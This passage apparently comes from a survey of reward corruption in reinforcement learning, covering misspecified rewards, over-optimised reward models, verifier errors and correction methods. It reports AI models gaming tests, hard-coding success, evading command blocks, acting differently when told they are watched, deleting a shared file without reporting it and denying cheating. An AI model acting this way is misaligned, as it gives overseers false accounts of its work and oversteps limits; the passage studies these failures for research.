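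Finally, the agent in a CRMDP always knows which state it is in, even when its reward is wrong. Many real faults affect both the reward and the agent's knowledge of its state. A cleaning robot with a broken camera misjudges how clean the room is, and it may also be wrong about which room it is in. Even safe states are then less useful, because the robot might believe it is back in the laboratory when it is not.

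Later models relax some of these assumptions. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent that receives only observations and rewards, not the state itself, in an environment that can have infinitely many states. The paper also adds a function for the corruption of the agent's policy, because a physical agent is part of its environment and its actions may alter the program that chooses its later actions. When such an agent predicts the effect of adopting a policy, it can either allow for the chance that something will change the policy later or assume that it will follow the policy forever. Everitt and Hutter distinguish these predictions because an agent that makes the second kind overlooks how its actions may change its own policy.

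*REALab* (2020) extends the corruption function from rewards to feedback in general, including the answers to an agent's questions. In this model, the person who gives the feedback is part of the state of the world. The feedback is stored in registers that the agent can manipulate like any other physical object, and tampering means changing the stored value.

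## Reward misspecification

In reward misspecification, the designers cause the gap between observed and true reward by specifying the wrong reward function. The computer evaluates that function as specified, so checking the sensors and hardware won't reveal the fault.

In 2018, Everitt and Hutter gave two reasons why designers seldom get the reward function right. Designers do not fully know what they want, and they can't put everything they do know into a program, because programs have bugs and computing power and programming time are limited. A poor reward function may still do little damage in a weak agent. Everitt and Hutter observed that most AI systems of the time had rough reward functions that would have served their designers badly if optimised to the extreme. The systems were still useful because they were not capable enough to optimise their rewards that far and had few ways to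 act on the world.

### Two games and a bicycle

In CoastRunners, the game in which the boat circled instead of racing, players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's researchers wanted their agent to win the race and used the game's points as its reward. The agent circled, crashing into other boats and objects, and scored on average about 20% more than human players. Points are a fair guide to progress for people, because a player who wants to win follows the course and passes the targets on the way. The agent's reward did not depend on following the course, and it earned more by circling.

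In RoadRunner, the player flees down a road from an adversary while dodging trucks. Saunders and colleagues found in 2017 that their agent preferred to die at the end of the first level, avoiding the harder second level. Everitt and Hutter class this, like the boat race, as a misspecified reward function. A person would count reaching the second level as progress, but the agent presumably expected fewer points there.

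Rewarding the boat only for winning, with no points for targets, would stop it from circling. But an untrained boat drives almost at random, so it may never finish a race and would then have no reward to learn from. Designers therefore often add rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an agent from 1998 that steered a bicycle and earned reward for moving closer to a goal. It learned to circle the goal at varying distances without ever reaching it.

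Ng, Harada and Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s) that measures progress, and a move from s to s′ earns the difference:

F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

(If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the formula also multiplies Φ(s′) by the discount factor.) Suppose Φ rises by 1 for every metre closer to the goal. Riding ten metres closer adds 10 to the reward, riding ten metres away subtracts 10, and riding a full circle adds nothing. Extra rewards of this form speed up learning without changing which policies are best. They cannot correct the original reward, so the designer still has to state the goal properly.

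### Rewards that treat means as ends

Many rewards for intermediate steps do not follow this formula. Marklund and colleagues proved that even a small reward of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are a means to something else. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to stay healthy. An assistant that wrongly assumes the person enjoys them will keep cooking vegetables, when a healthier kind of ice cream would have made the person happier.

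Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a waiting state, where the reward is 0. The second state, the means, has a reward of −1. The third, the end that the human cares about, has a large reward M. At each step, the agent can stay or try to move on. A move from the waiting state succeeds only with a small probability ε. A move from the means always leads to the end, and the agent always returns from the end to the waiting state.

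Let M be 100 and ε be 1/98. The agent then waits for 98 steps on average, so a full round takes 100 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.99 per step. This is the best any policy can do. The worst policy goes to the means and stays there, earning −1 per step. Now suppose the designers use a proxy in place of the true reward function. The proxy is correct except at the means, where it gives M/20, or 5, instead of −1.

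| Reward per step | Going round all three states | Staying at the means |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.99 | −1 |
| Proxy reward | 1.05 | 5 |

An agent that optimises the proxy stays at the means forever. With these numbers, any proxy reward above about 1.01 at the means has the same effect, even though each visit to the end earns 100. The agent can collect the small reward at every step, but it must wait a long time for each visit to the end.

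The general result uses the idea of value. The value of a state, V, measures how much reward can be expected to follow from it under the best policy, compared with the average. In the example, the means has a value about 97 higher than the waiting state, because the end is one step away. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from shifting and rescaling,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward. A β of 3% is already too much here. It gives the means a proxy reward of 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97, or about 1.9. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the agent ends up with −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough.

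This happens because the agent can't visit the highly rewarding state often and can easily return to a state that has high value but low reward. The limit on visits violates an assumption behind the negative results for corrupt reward MDPs, which is that the agent can stay in any state. Letting the agent stay at the end would remove the trap, since it would then earn 100 at every step.

Designers sometimes reward means to an end on purpose, but learned reward functions can acquire the same flaw by accident. In a common method, people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the training procedure assumes that they prefer the clip that contains more reward. In practice, people also consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people judge clips this way, and each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the learned reward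 equals the value plus a constant (β = 1), even with unlimited data. With longer clips, the learned function is a mixture of reward and value.

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards and got results much like this. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key, which completes the level and ends the game. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, it moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding and never caught him. Marklund and colleagues think a different error also contributed to the failure in Private Eye, since the agent sometimes jumped and missed, as if the learned reward function rewarded near misses.

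Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect real learned rewards to be messier than an exact mixture of reward and value. Their model of human judgement also assumes that people know the true value of each state. People may instead judge something else, such as how much worse an action is than the best one available. Knox and colleagues showed in 2024 that using this exact quantity as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged, but agents trained on approximations of it did poorly in their experiments.

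Marklund and colleagues argue that correcting the reward when developers notice an agent stuck on a ladder may not be enough. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, and later for longer. If the reward model has learned to favour the one-minute exercise, the AI therapist gets the most reward by repeating it forever, since a cured patient yields no more reward. The provider could patch this, but the system might then settle on another intermediate step, which would need its own patch.

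### Over-optimised reward models

Even a reward model with no bias towards means has some errors, and training selects for them. Over-optimisation occurs when an agent's score from the reward model keeps rising while its true performance falls. Suppose, for example, that a reward model is sound except that one answer in a thousand contains something that earns an undeserved top score. If a developer generates ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a faulty one is 1%. With 1,000 answers the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%, although the reward model is equally accurate in all three cases. Reinforcement learning searches differently, but it also makes answers that scored well more frequent.

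*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues that shows reward misspecification in Atari games. The experimenters trained a reward model, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's performance rose according to the reward model, while its actual game score plummeted. A developer who had watched only the reward model would have seen steady improvement. Most conversations with a language model have no separate score to check the reward model against.

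A misspecified reward can give a language model a strange habit. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts an explanation that OpenAI published in April 2026. The company had created a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and it scored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures higher than comparable answers that did not. The trained models began to mention such creatures, OpenAI used some of their output to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning the creatures excessively.

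### Code that passes its tests without working

Developers often reward code for passing unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, a program that determines whether a year is a leap year might be tested on 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that checks only whether the year is divisible by four passes all three tests, but it is wrong about 1900. A program that only stores the three answers also passes, but it is useless for any other year. Both programs earn full reward even though the test software works correctly.

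*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes unit tests as inherently incomplete, because no finite set of tests covers every input. It adds that rewards for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps, so a model can earn full reward for a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. Such gaps are systematic, unlike the random errors some verifiers make.

Models have learned to exploit misspecified rewards. Rogero quotes reasoning that OpenAI recorded during training, in which a model noticed that the tests only called the main function and checked what it returned. The model decided to skip the work and report success whenever the input was empty. Rogero also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on OpenAI's o3 model. When a person's instructions conflicted with what the grading program would reward, o3 favoured the grading program,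 and more strongly as training went on.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily store the expected answers or edit the test files, which is a form of tampering. Adding tests that the agents could not see improved detection only minimally, even though stored answers would fail such tests. A language model that read the code was highly effective at detecting the cheating, at least in unambiguous cases.

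Some shortcuts produce working code. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, and Rogero reports that 63% of the successes came from finding a known solution rather than working one out. This may be acceptable if the purpose is to fix a bug, but if the purpose is to teach a model to program, rewarding these successes strengthens its skill at finding solutions instead.

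Developers can also close loopholes one by one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, used past incidents to identify eight recurring flaws in automatic agent benchmarks and turned them into a checklist for designers. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring an answer from file information. Making the environments harder to exploit cut the rate of cheating by 87.7%.

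Such repairs work on the loopholes designers know about. According to Rogero, when the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain commands for reaching the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried other commands to get around the block.

### How often current models cheat

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that frontier models were often reward hacking and that asking them to stop did little. Rogero reproduces the results. With the original prompt, models cheated in 80% of runs. They also cheated in 80% of runs when the prompt asked them not to cheat, in 70% when it asked them not to "reward hack", and in 95% when it told them to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

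The newest models from some developers cheat much less. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes interfering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

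| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

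These rates are not directly comparable with METR's, because the tasks differ. They are also uncertain: Faisal notes that the range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar rates means little. Still, the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, and it shows that heavy cheating is avoidable in current models. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

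A model that rarely cheats in a test may cheat more often in ordinary use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that peralice calls tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it to cheat, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Across a set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%, whereas Gray Swan measured the same rate for both. In some of those runs, Fable 5.2 also misreported the numbers in its own code, and peralice at first mistook the grader's correct verdicts for errors.

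The choice of task matters just as much. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Thaman measured cheating rates between 0% and 13.9%, but some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated on harder versions. Findings also differ on whether more capable models cheat more. Of the studies Rogero compares, two found that they generally do, though each found one model family that was an exception, and another found the opposite.

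Cheating rates for single agents may also understate the problem when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Agents learned that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". The cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. A shared record of agents' work can therefore spread a loophole that only a few of them would find alone.

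### Errors that are harmless or helpful

Not every error in a reward function makes training worse. In April 2026, Shang and colleagues sorted reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones by analysing policy gradient training, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement. This method generates answers and raises the probability of those that score above the model's current average. In the simplest version of their analysis, the upward push on an answer y is

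π(y) × (r(y) − r̄)

where π(y) is the current probability of the answer, r(y) its reward and r̄ the average reward. An error matters only to the extent that it changes these pushes.

One benign error is a wrong reward that is still below the average reward at the start of training. If a bad answer deserves −1 and receives −0.5 while the average is 0, training suppresses the answer either way. Another is a wrong reward for an answer that the model almost never produces, because the answer's low probability keeps its effect on training small. The proof guarantees this only if the initial probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so a loophole that is harmless in a short run may matter in a longer one.

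The beneficial errors are in the rewards for mediocre answers. Suppose a model gives a fully correct answer 1% of the time, a partly correct one 50% of the time and a wrong one 49% of the time. The true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the average is 0.26. The next table compares the pushes under these rewards with those under a proxy that gives no credit for partly correct answers, which lowers the average to 0.01.

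| Answer | Probability | Push with true rewards | Push without partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 0.01 | 0.0074 | 0.0099 |
| Partly correct | 0.50 | 0.1200 | −0.0050 |
| Wrong | 0.49 | −0.1274 | −0.0049 |

With the true rewards, the push towards partly correct answers is about 16 times as strong as the push towards fully correct ones. Most of the model's answers are soon only partly correct, and it then improves very slowly. Shang and colleagues proved that training can stall like this for arbitrarily long. With the less accurate reward, only the fully correct answer gains probability.

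The same mechanism can cause harm when a bad answer wrongly receives a middling reward. Even if that answer never becomes the highest-scoring one, training can still move the model toward it and delay progress. Partial credit for code or mathematics can therefore hurt if the model is much more likely to be partly right than fully right at the start. Marklund and colleagues warn against rewarding intermediate steps for a different reason. In their example, the agent stays at the intermediate step instead of going on to the goal, even after training has found the best policy for the proxy reward.

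The proofs assume a simplified policy, a single question and exact knowledge of the average effect of each update. In experiments with real language models, Shang and colleagues used their categories to improve the standard test of reward models, which measures how often the reward model ranks a better answer above a worse one. Weighting mistakes by their harm usually better predicted a language model's performance after training, but the prediction was sometimes still weak. Developers therefore cannot judge a reward function by its accuracy alone, because its effect also depends on what the language model already tends to do.

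### Learning the reward and updating it

Leike and colleagues proposed that, for complex tasks, designers should train reward models on people's feedback instead of writing reward functions themselves. The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it. A suitable reward function always exists in principle, because it could reward the agent only when its whole history of behaviour is acceptable. Whether a model can learn such a function from a practical amount of feedback is much less certain.

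People continue to give feedback while the agent trains, unlike in the Atari experiment, where the reward model was frozen. When the agent finds a loophole, people see the new behaviour among the examples they judge. They mark it down, the reward model lowers its score, and the agent loses the incentive to continue. Leike and colleagues cite several successes in games and simulated movement. But they say that whether people can close loopholes fast enough in practice is one of the biggest open questions, and possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

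The method fails when people can't recognise bad behaviour. In an early example that Rogero mentions, a simulated claw had to grab a ball. It learned to hover in front of the ball, which looked like a successful grasp to the person watching. More feedback from the same viewpoint would have reinforced this behaviour. People can also mistake good behaviour for bad. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, once won a game partly through a move that no human would have recommended, and a cautious judge might have marked it as an error.

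For tasks that people can't judge unaided, Leike and colleagues suggest training simpler agents to help. Someone assessing a novel could use one agent to summarise the plot and another to check the grammar. Each helper's task is easier than writing the novel, so people can train it in the ordinary way. But if a helper's reward was wrong, its mistakes affect the judgements used to train the next agent. Leike and colleagues leave open whether such errors grow or shrink from one stage to the next.

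Collecting more comparisons does not fix the confusion of means and ends either, because the proof by Marklund and colleagues already assumes unlimited data. The training procedure would need a better account of why people prefer one clip to another. Even an accurate reward model does not stop an agent from changing the model's input or its stored score.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

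Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps the written reward function but does not take it literally. The agent treats it as evidence about what the designers wanted, much as the CR agent treats observed rewards as evidence of true ones. The method assumes that designers choose a reward function because it leads to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. As a formula,

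P(r̃ | r) ∝ exp(λ G)

Here r̃ is the written reward and r is a candidate for the true reward. G is the amount of r that an agent would collect in the designers' test environment if it optimised r̃, and λ represents how carefully the designers choose. The agent uses Bayes' rule to combine this with its initial beliefs about r.

Suppose designers test a delivery robot on ground with dirt paths and grass. They write a reward function that penalises walking on grass, and they don't mention lava because there is none. The robot considers several candidates for the true reward. If the designers preferred grass to dirt, their function would have led to bad routes in the test, so that candidate becomes unlikely. Candidates that differ only in how bad lava is fit the written function equally well, because the test had no lava, so the robot stays uncertain about it. If there is lava on a later route,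 an ordinary agent would apply the written reward, which has no penalty for lava, and walk straight across, while a robot that plans for the worst of the plausible candidates would go round.

This caution also makes the robot avoid new things that are harmless or useful. The calculation takes a lot of computation, because to compare written rewards, the robot has to work out what behaviour each of them would have produced. The robot can also only consider candidate rewards that its designers have given it the means to describe, so if it has no way to represent lava as a distinct kind of ground, it can't be uncertain about it.

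The method also depends on the written reward having worked in the test environment, so it suits a reward function that was adequate there but may fail when the agent later encounters something new. CoastRunners was a different kind of failure, because the boat circled in the same game for which its designers had chosen the reward. An agent that assumed they had chosen well for that game would conclude that they probably wanted it to circle.

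## Sensory error

In a sensory error, the reward function matches what the designers want, but its input is false or incomplete in some states, or a fault changes the reward before it reaches the agent.

In Everitt and colleagues' shower example, the fault occurs between the reward function and the agent. It may be a short circuit or a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past its allotted memory and overwrites other data.

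A reward function can also give the wrong reward because its input is misleading. Suppose a self-driving car earns reward for reaching an address, and a bug in its GPS receiver reports arrival whenever the car is in a certain underpass. The designers were right to reward arrival, but the car gets the reward in the underpass because the receiver reports the wrong position. Accurate input can also mislead. If a robot vacuum cleaner earns reward for the share of clean floor in its camera image, it can collect full reward by facing a clean corner while the rest of the room stays dirty. Each image is accurate, but together they misrepresent the room because the robot chooses where to look.

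Rewriting the reward function would not help the car, which needs a working receiver. The vacuum cleaner could keep its reward function if the image came from a fixed camera on the ceiling.

### Faults an agent finds and faults it makes

The robot in the shower finds its fault by chance while trying out actions, then seeks it out because the fault gives more reward than cleaning does.

A sensor that reads too low keeps the robot away instead. If an engineer later repairs the sensor, the robot may not return often enough to learn that the reading has changed.

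In both cases, the fault existed before the agent found it, but an agent can also create one. The car might cover its antenna, for example, if this made the receiver report the wrong place. Engineers can look for existing faults by driving the car around and comparing its reported position with a map, but this test won't reveal a fault that appears only once the car interferes with the receiver. The vacuum cleaner is an intermediate case, because it only turns its camera and damages nothing, but its own action makes the information misleading. The most extreme case is the delusion box, which lets an agent replace its observations altogether.

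### The tomato-watering gridworld

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small test environments for such failures. In each, the agent moves one square at a time on a board of at most ten by ten squares. The agent sees only the observed reward, while a hidden performance function, which corresponds to the true reward, scores what the designers want.

In the tomato-watering gridworld, the agent has to water tomato plants and earns reward for tomatoes that appear watered. It can also use a bucket on the board to make all the tomatoes appear watered. The performance function counts only tomatoes that are actually watered. Leike and colleagues classify this gridworld, along with a simplified boat race, as reward gaming, a term they use for both introducing errors into the reward and exploiting existing ones.

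Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on all the environments. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but did poorly on the performance function in the environments where it differed from that reward. The agents never see the performance function, which may make the test seem unfair. The researchers reply that agents in safety-critical work are likely to face the same situation, and that some algorithms can find the right behaviour even when the initial reward is wrong.

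Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, reran the gridworlds with language models. They gave each model the board as text, told it which symbol it was and which moves it could make, and left out the task and the rewards, so that the models would not simply recall a well-known safety test. Four models, which newer ones have since overtaken, played 100 episodes of up to 50 moves each. These are the average scores for tomato watering:

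| Model | Observed reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Models with higher observed reward kept fewer tomatoes watered. All four scored far below the best possible scores, which Çağatan and Zhao put at about 55 for observed reward and 15 for hidden reward. However, they took these estimates from the 2017 paper, whose episodes could last twice as long.

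Çağatan and Zhao say the gaps are consistent with the models exploiting the observation channel. The evidence is weak because nobody had told the models to water tomatoes, and a model that used the bucket without understanding it would produce the same gap. Çağatan and Zhao checked for this kind of confusion only in the boat race. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that the Thinking version reached without being told. Good scores can also be accidental. In a gridworld that tests whether agents resist being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the off-switch square for an object to collect and walked into it.

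The training experiments are stronger evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the gridworlds. Tomato watering was not among them, but one of the four, absent supervisor, has a comparable fault. A shortcut to the goal crosses a penalty square, and the agent receives the penalty only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is in effect a sensor that is switched off in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is on.

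Before training, the models scored close to the minimum, with no such gap between observed reward and hidden score. After training, the largest model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. In the boat race, both of these models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. In a gridworld where the two scores were identical, training worked at every model size.

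Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to a lack of exploration. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding shortcut immediately, so they never tried the safe route. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this. A longer record of past moves and a small bonus for varied output had no effect, and a larger bonus made the models incoherent.

### The verifier as a sensor

A verifier plays the same role in training a language model as the camera does for the vacuum cleaner. It can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one (a false negative). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because it expects 1/3.

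Verifiers that apply fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* found that open-source checkers often miss equivalent answers in a different format. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Language models used as verifiers are more likely to accept wrong answers, and some have accepted an answer consisting only of a colon. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

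### Correcting for known error rates

The correction by Wang and colleagues for known error rates also applies to verifiers. Write p for the false-positive rate and m for the false-negative rate. The numbers x₁ and x₀, which replace an observed 1 and an observed 0, have to make the average right for both kinds of answer:

- Correct answers: (1 − m)x₁ + m x₀ = 1
- Wrong answers: p x₁ + (1 − p)x₀ = 0

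The second equation gives x₀ = −p x₁/(1 − p). Putting this into the first gives

x₁ = (1 − p)/(1 − p − m) and x₀ = −p/(1 − p − m)

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, these formulas give the same values as the earlier example, 9/7 (about 1.29) and −1/7 (about −0.14). Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct. The verifier accepts 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52% of all answers, so the uncorrected average is 0.52. The corrected average is 0.52 × 0.9/0.7 − 0.48 × 0.1/0.7 = 0.6, the true average.

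For rewards with more than two levels, Wang and colleagues list the probability of mistaking each level for any other in a table called a confusion matrix, then invert the matrix to correct the rewards. In five Atari games with artificial errors, these corrections raised the average score of a standard learning algorithm by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%.

The correction makes individual rewards more variable. If both error rates are 45%, an observed 1 counts as 5.5 and an observed 0 as −4.5, so the agent needs many readings before the average settles. For the language model verifier with 33.6% and 16.2% errors, the bound of Wang and colleagues implies about four times as much data as with perfect rewards. They suggest mixing corrected and uncorrected rewards, which adds some bias but makes the rewards less variable.

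For pass-or-fail rewards, the correction does less than it seems to. If the error rates are the same for all answers, the average observed reward is

p + (1 − p − m) × true reward

As long as p and m add up to less than 1, a better answer still receives a higher reward on average, so the correction only shifts and stretches the scale. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, examines when verifier errors only slow learning and when they reverse it. According to Egashira and colleagues' summary of the result, training can still succeed fully if the two rates add up to less than 1, but collapses if they add up to more.

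*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests this theory on two small language models that learned school mathematics from a verifier with artificial errors. The errors reduced the models' accuracy, and the loss persisted even with substantially more computation.

### What corrections achieved in practice

Cai and colleagues adapted the method to language models in two versions. The backward correction uses both error rates, as above. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. For example, if 20% of correct answers are rejected, an accepted answer counts as 0.2 and a rejected one as −0.8. Correct answers then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Wrong answers average −0.70 if the false-positive rate is 10% and −0.50 if it is 30%, so training discourages them in both cases, and the unknown false-positive rate affects only how strongly it does so.

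Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rule-based verifier rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10% of them is enough. When the verifier wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* applies a similar correction with estimated error rates, and Gupta and Joshi report that it gains up to 6.7 points in mathematics.

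Both teams apply the correction late in the calculation because the usual training method would cancel any shift or stretch applied earlier. That method compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question, then divides the difference by the spread of those rewards. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in the learning rate, which is the size of each training step.

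In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) used the correction to train agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Their verifier was a model that judged whether the agent had completed the task from the instruction and a screenshot of the final screen. They wrote 7,560 tasks for three operating systems and set aside a third of the tasks to measure the verifier's error rates. The table shows success rates on three separate benchmarks for agents that were each trained on one operating system.

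| Benchmark | Before training | Uncorrected reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

On average, the corrected reward gave a success rate 5.1 percentage points higher than the uncorrected one. For a single agent trained on all three systems, the gain was only 1.4 to 2.0 points. This gain should have been the larger one if the improvement came from removing bias, because the correction matters more when error rates differ between systems. Within one system, it mainly changes the reward's scale. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that rescaling does not affect training on average but can affect its stability. They report one success rate per setup and no measure of variation between runs, so part of the gain may be chance.

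### Errors that the agent can seek out

These corrections assume that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that a verifier accepts any answer containing a certain word and rejects all wrong answers without it. Before training, 10% of wrong answers contain the word. The verifier also rejects 20% of correct answers without the word. The designers measure a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, then apply the correction.

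| Answer | True reward | Average observed reward | Average corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, without the word | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Wrong, without the word | 0 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Wrong, with the word | 0 | 1 | 1.29 |

The corrected rewards for wrong answers average zero, as intended, but only as long as one wrong answer in ten contains the word. A wrong answer with the word earns more than a correct one without it, so training makes the word more common. The correction even increases the error, from 1 to 1.29.

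Measuring the error rates again later would not solve the problem. Once all wrong answers contain the word, the false-positive rate is 100%. If the false-negative rate is still 20%, the formulas assign 0 to an accepted answer and 5 to a rejected one. The model would then get the most reward from rejected answers, which it could reliably produce by writing wrong answers without the word.

Error rates do change in this way during training. When Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted answers close to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Almost every answer then earned full reward, which left the model little to learn from. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model judge tended to accept answers that opened with a phrase typical of reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought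 Process:". A verifier can also make more errors because the model improves. One verifier without access to the right answers accepted 32% of wrong answers at first, but 83% as the model producing them grew stronger. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that the error rates they measured may become outdated as the agent improves and reaches new screens.

A correction can work even when the verifier's errors depend on the answer. The forward correction, for example, helped when the verifier rejected certain formats. A model gains nothing by producing correct answers that the verifier will reject. But Gupta and Joshi report that the same correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the reference answers were wrong in ways that matched the model's mistakes. Neither version of the correction has been tested against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

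Other methods require the designers to know only how common the errors are, not what they look like. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2026) assume that at each step, with probability ε, an adversary replaces the true reward with an arbitrary number, where ε is below one half. For each action in each state, their algorithm keeps all the observed rewards and computes a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of extreme values. If nineteen rewards are close to 0.8 and one is 1,000, the ordinary average is about 51, while the trimmed mean stays near 0.8. The algorithm also discards estimates outside a range that narrows as data accumulates.

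With more data, the algorithm's error shrinks towards a remainder that grows with √ε, and Maity and Mitra proved that no algorithm can avoid a remainder of this order. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) extended the method to agents that sometimes receive a false report of the state they have just reached, which the corrupt reward MDP does not allow for. The extension still assumes that a coin toss decides whether corruption occurs.

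The adversary in these models can choose a different false reward for every state, but it can't make corruption more frequent in one state than in another. A sensory error like the one in the shower does make it more frequent in one state. If the robot spends 1% of its time in the shower, only 1% of its readings are false, which seems well within the limit. The algorithm still can't correct them, because it averages the readings for each state separately, and every reading in the shower is 1, so there are no outliers to trim. In the proofs, a fixed policy collects the data, so the overall share of false readings can't grow during learning, but the robot would still conclude that the shower is the best place to be. If it collected its own data, nearly all of its readings would eventually be false.

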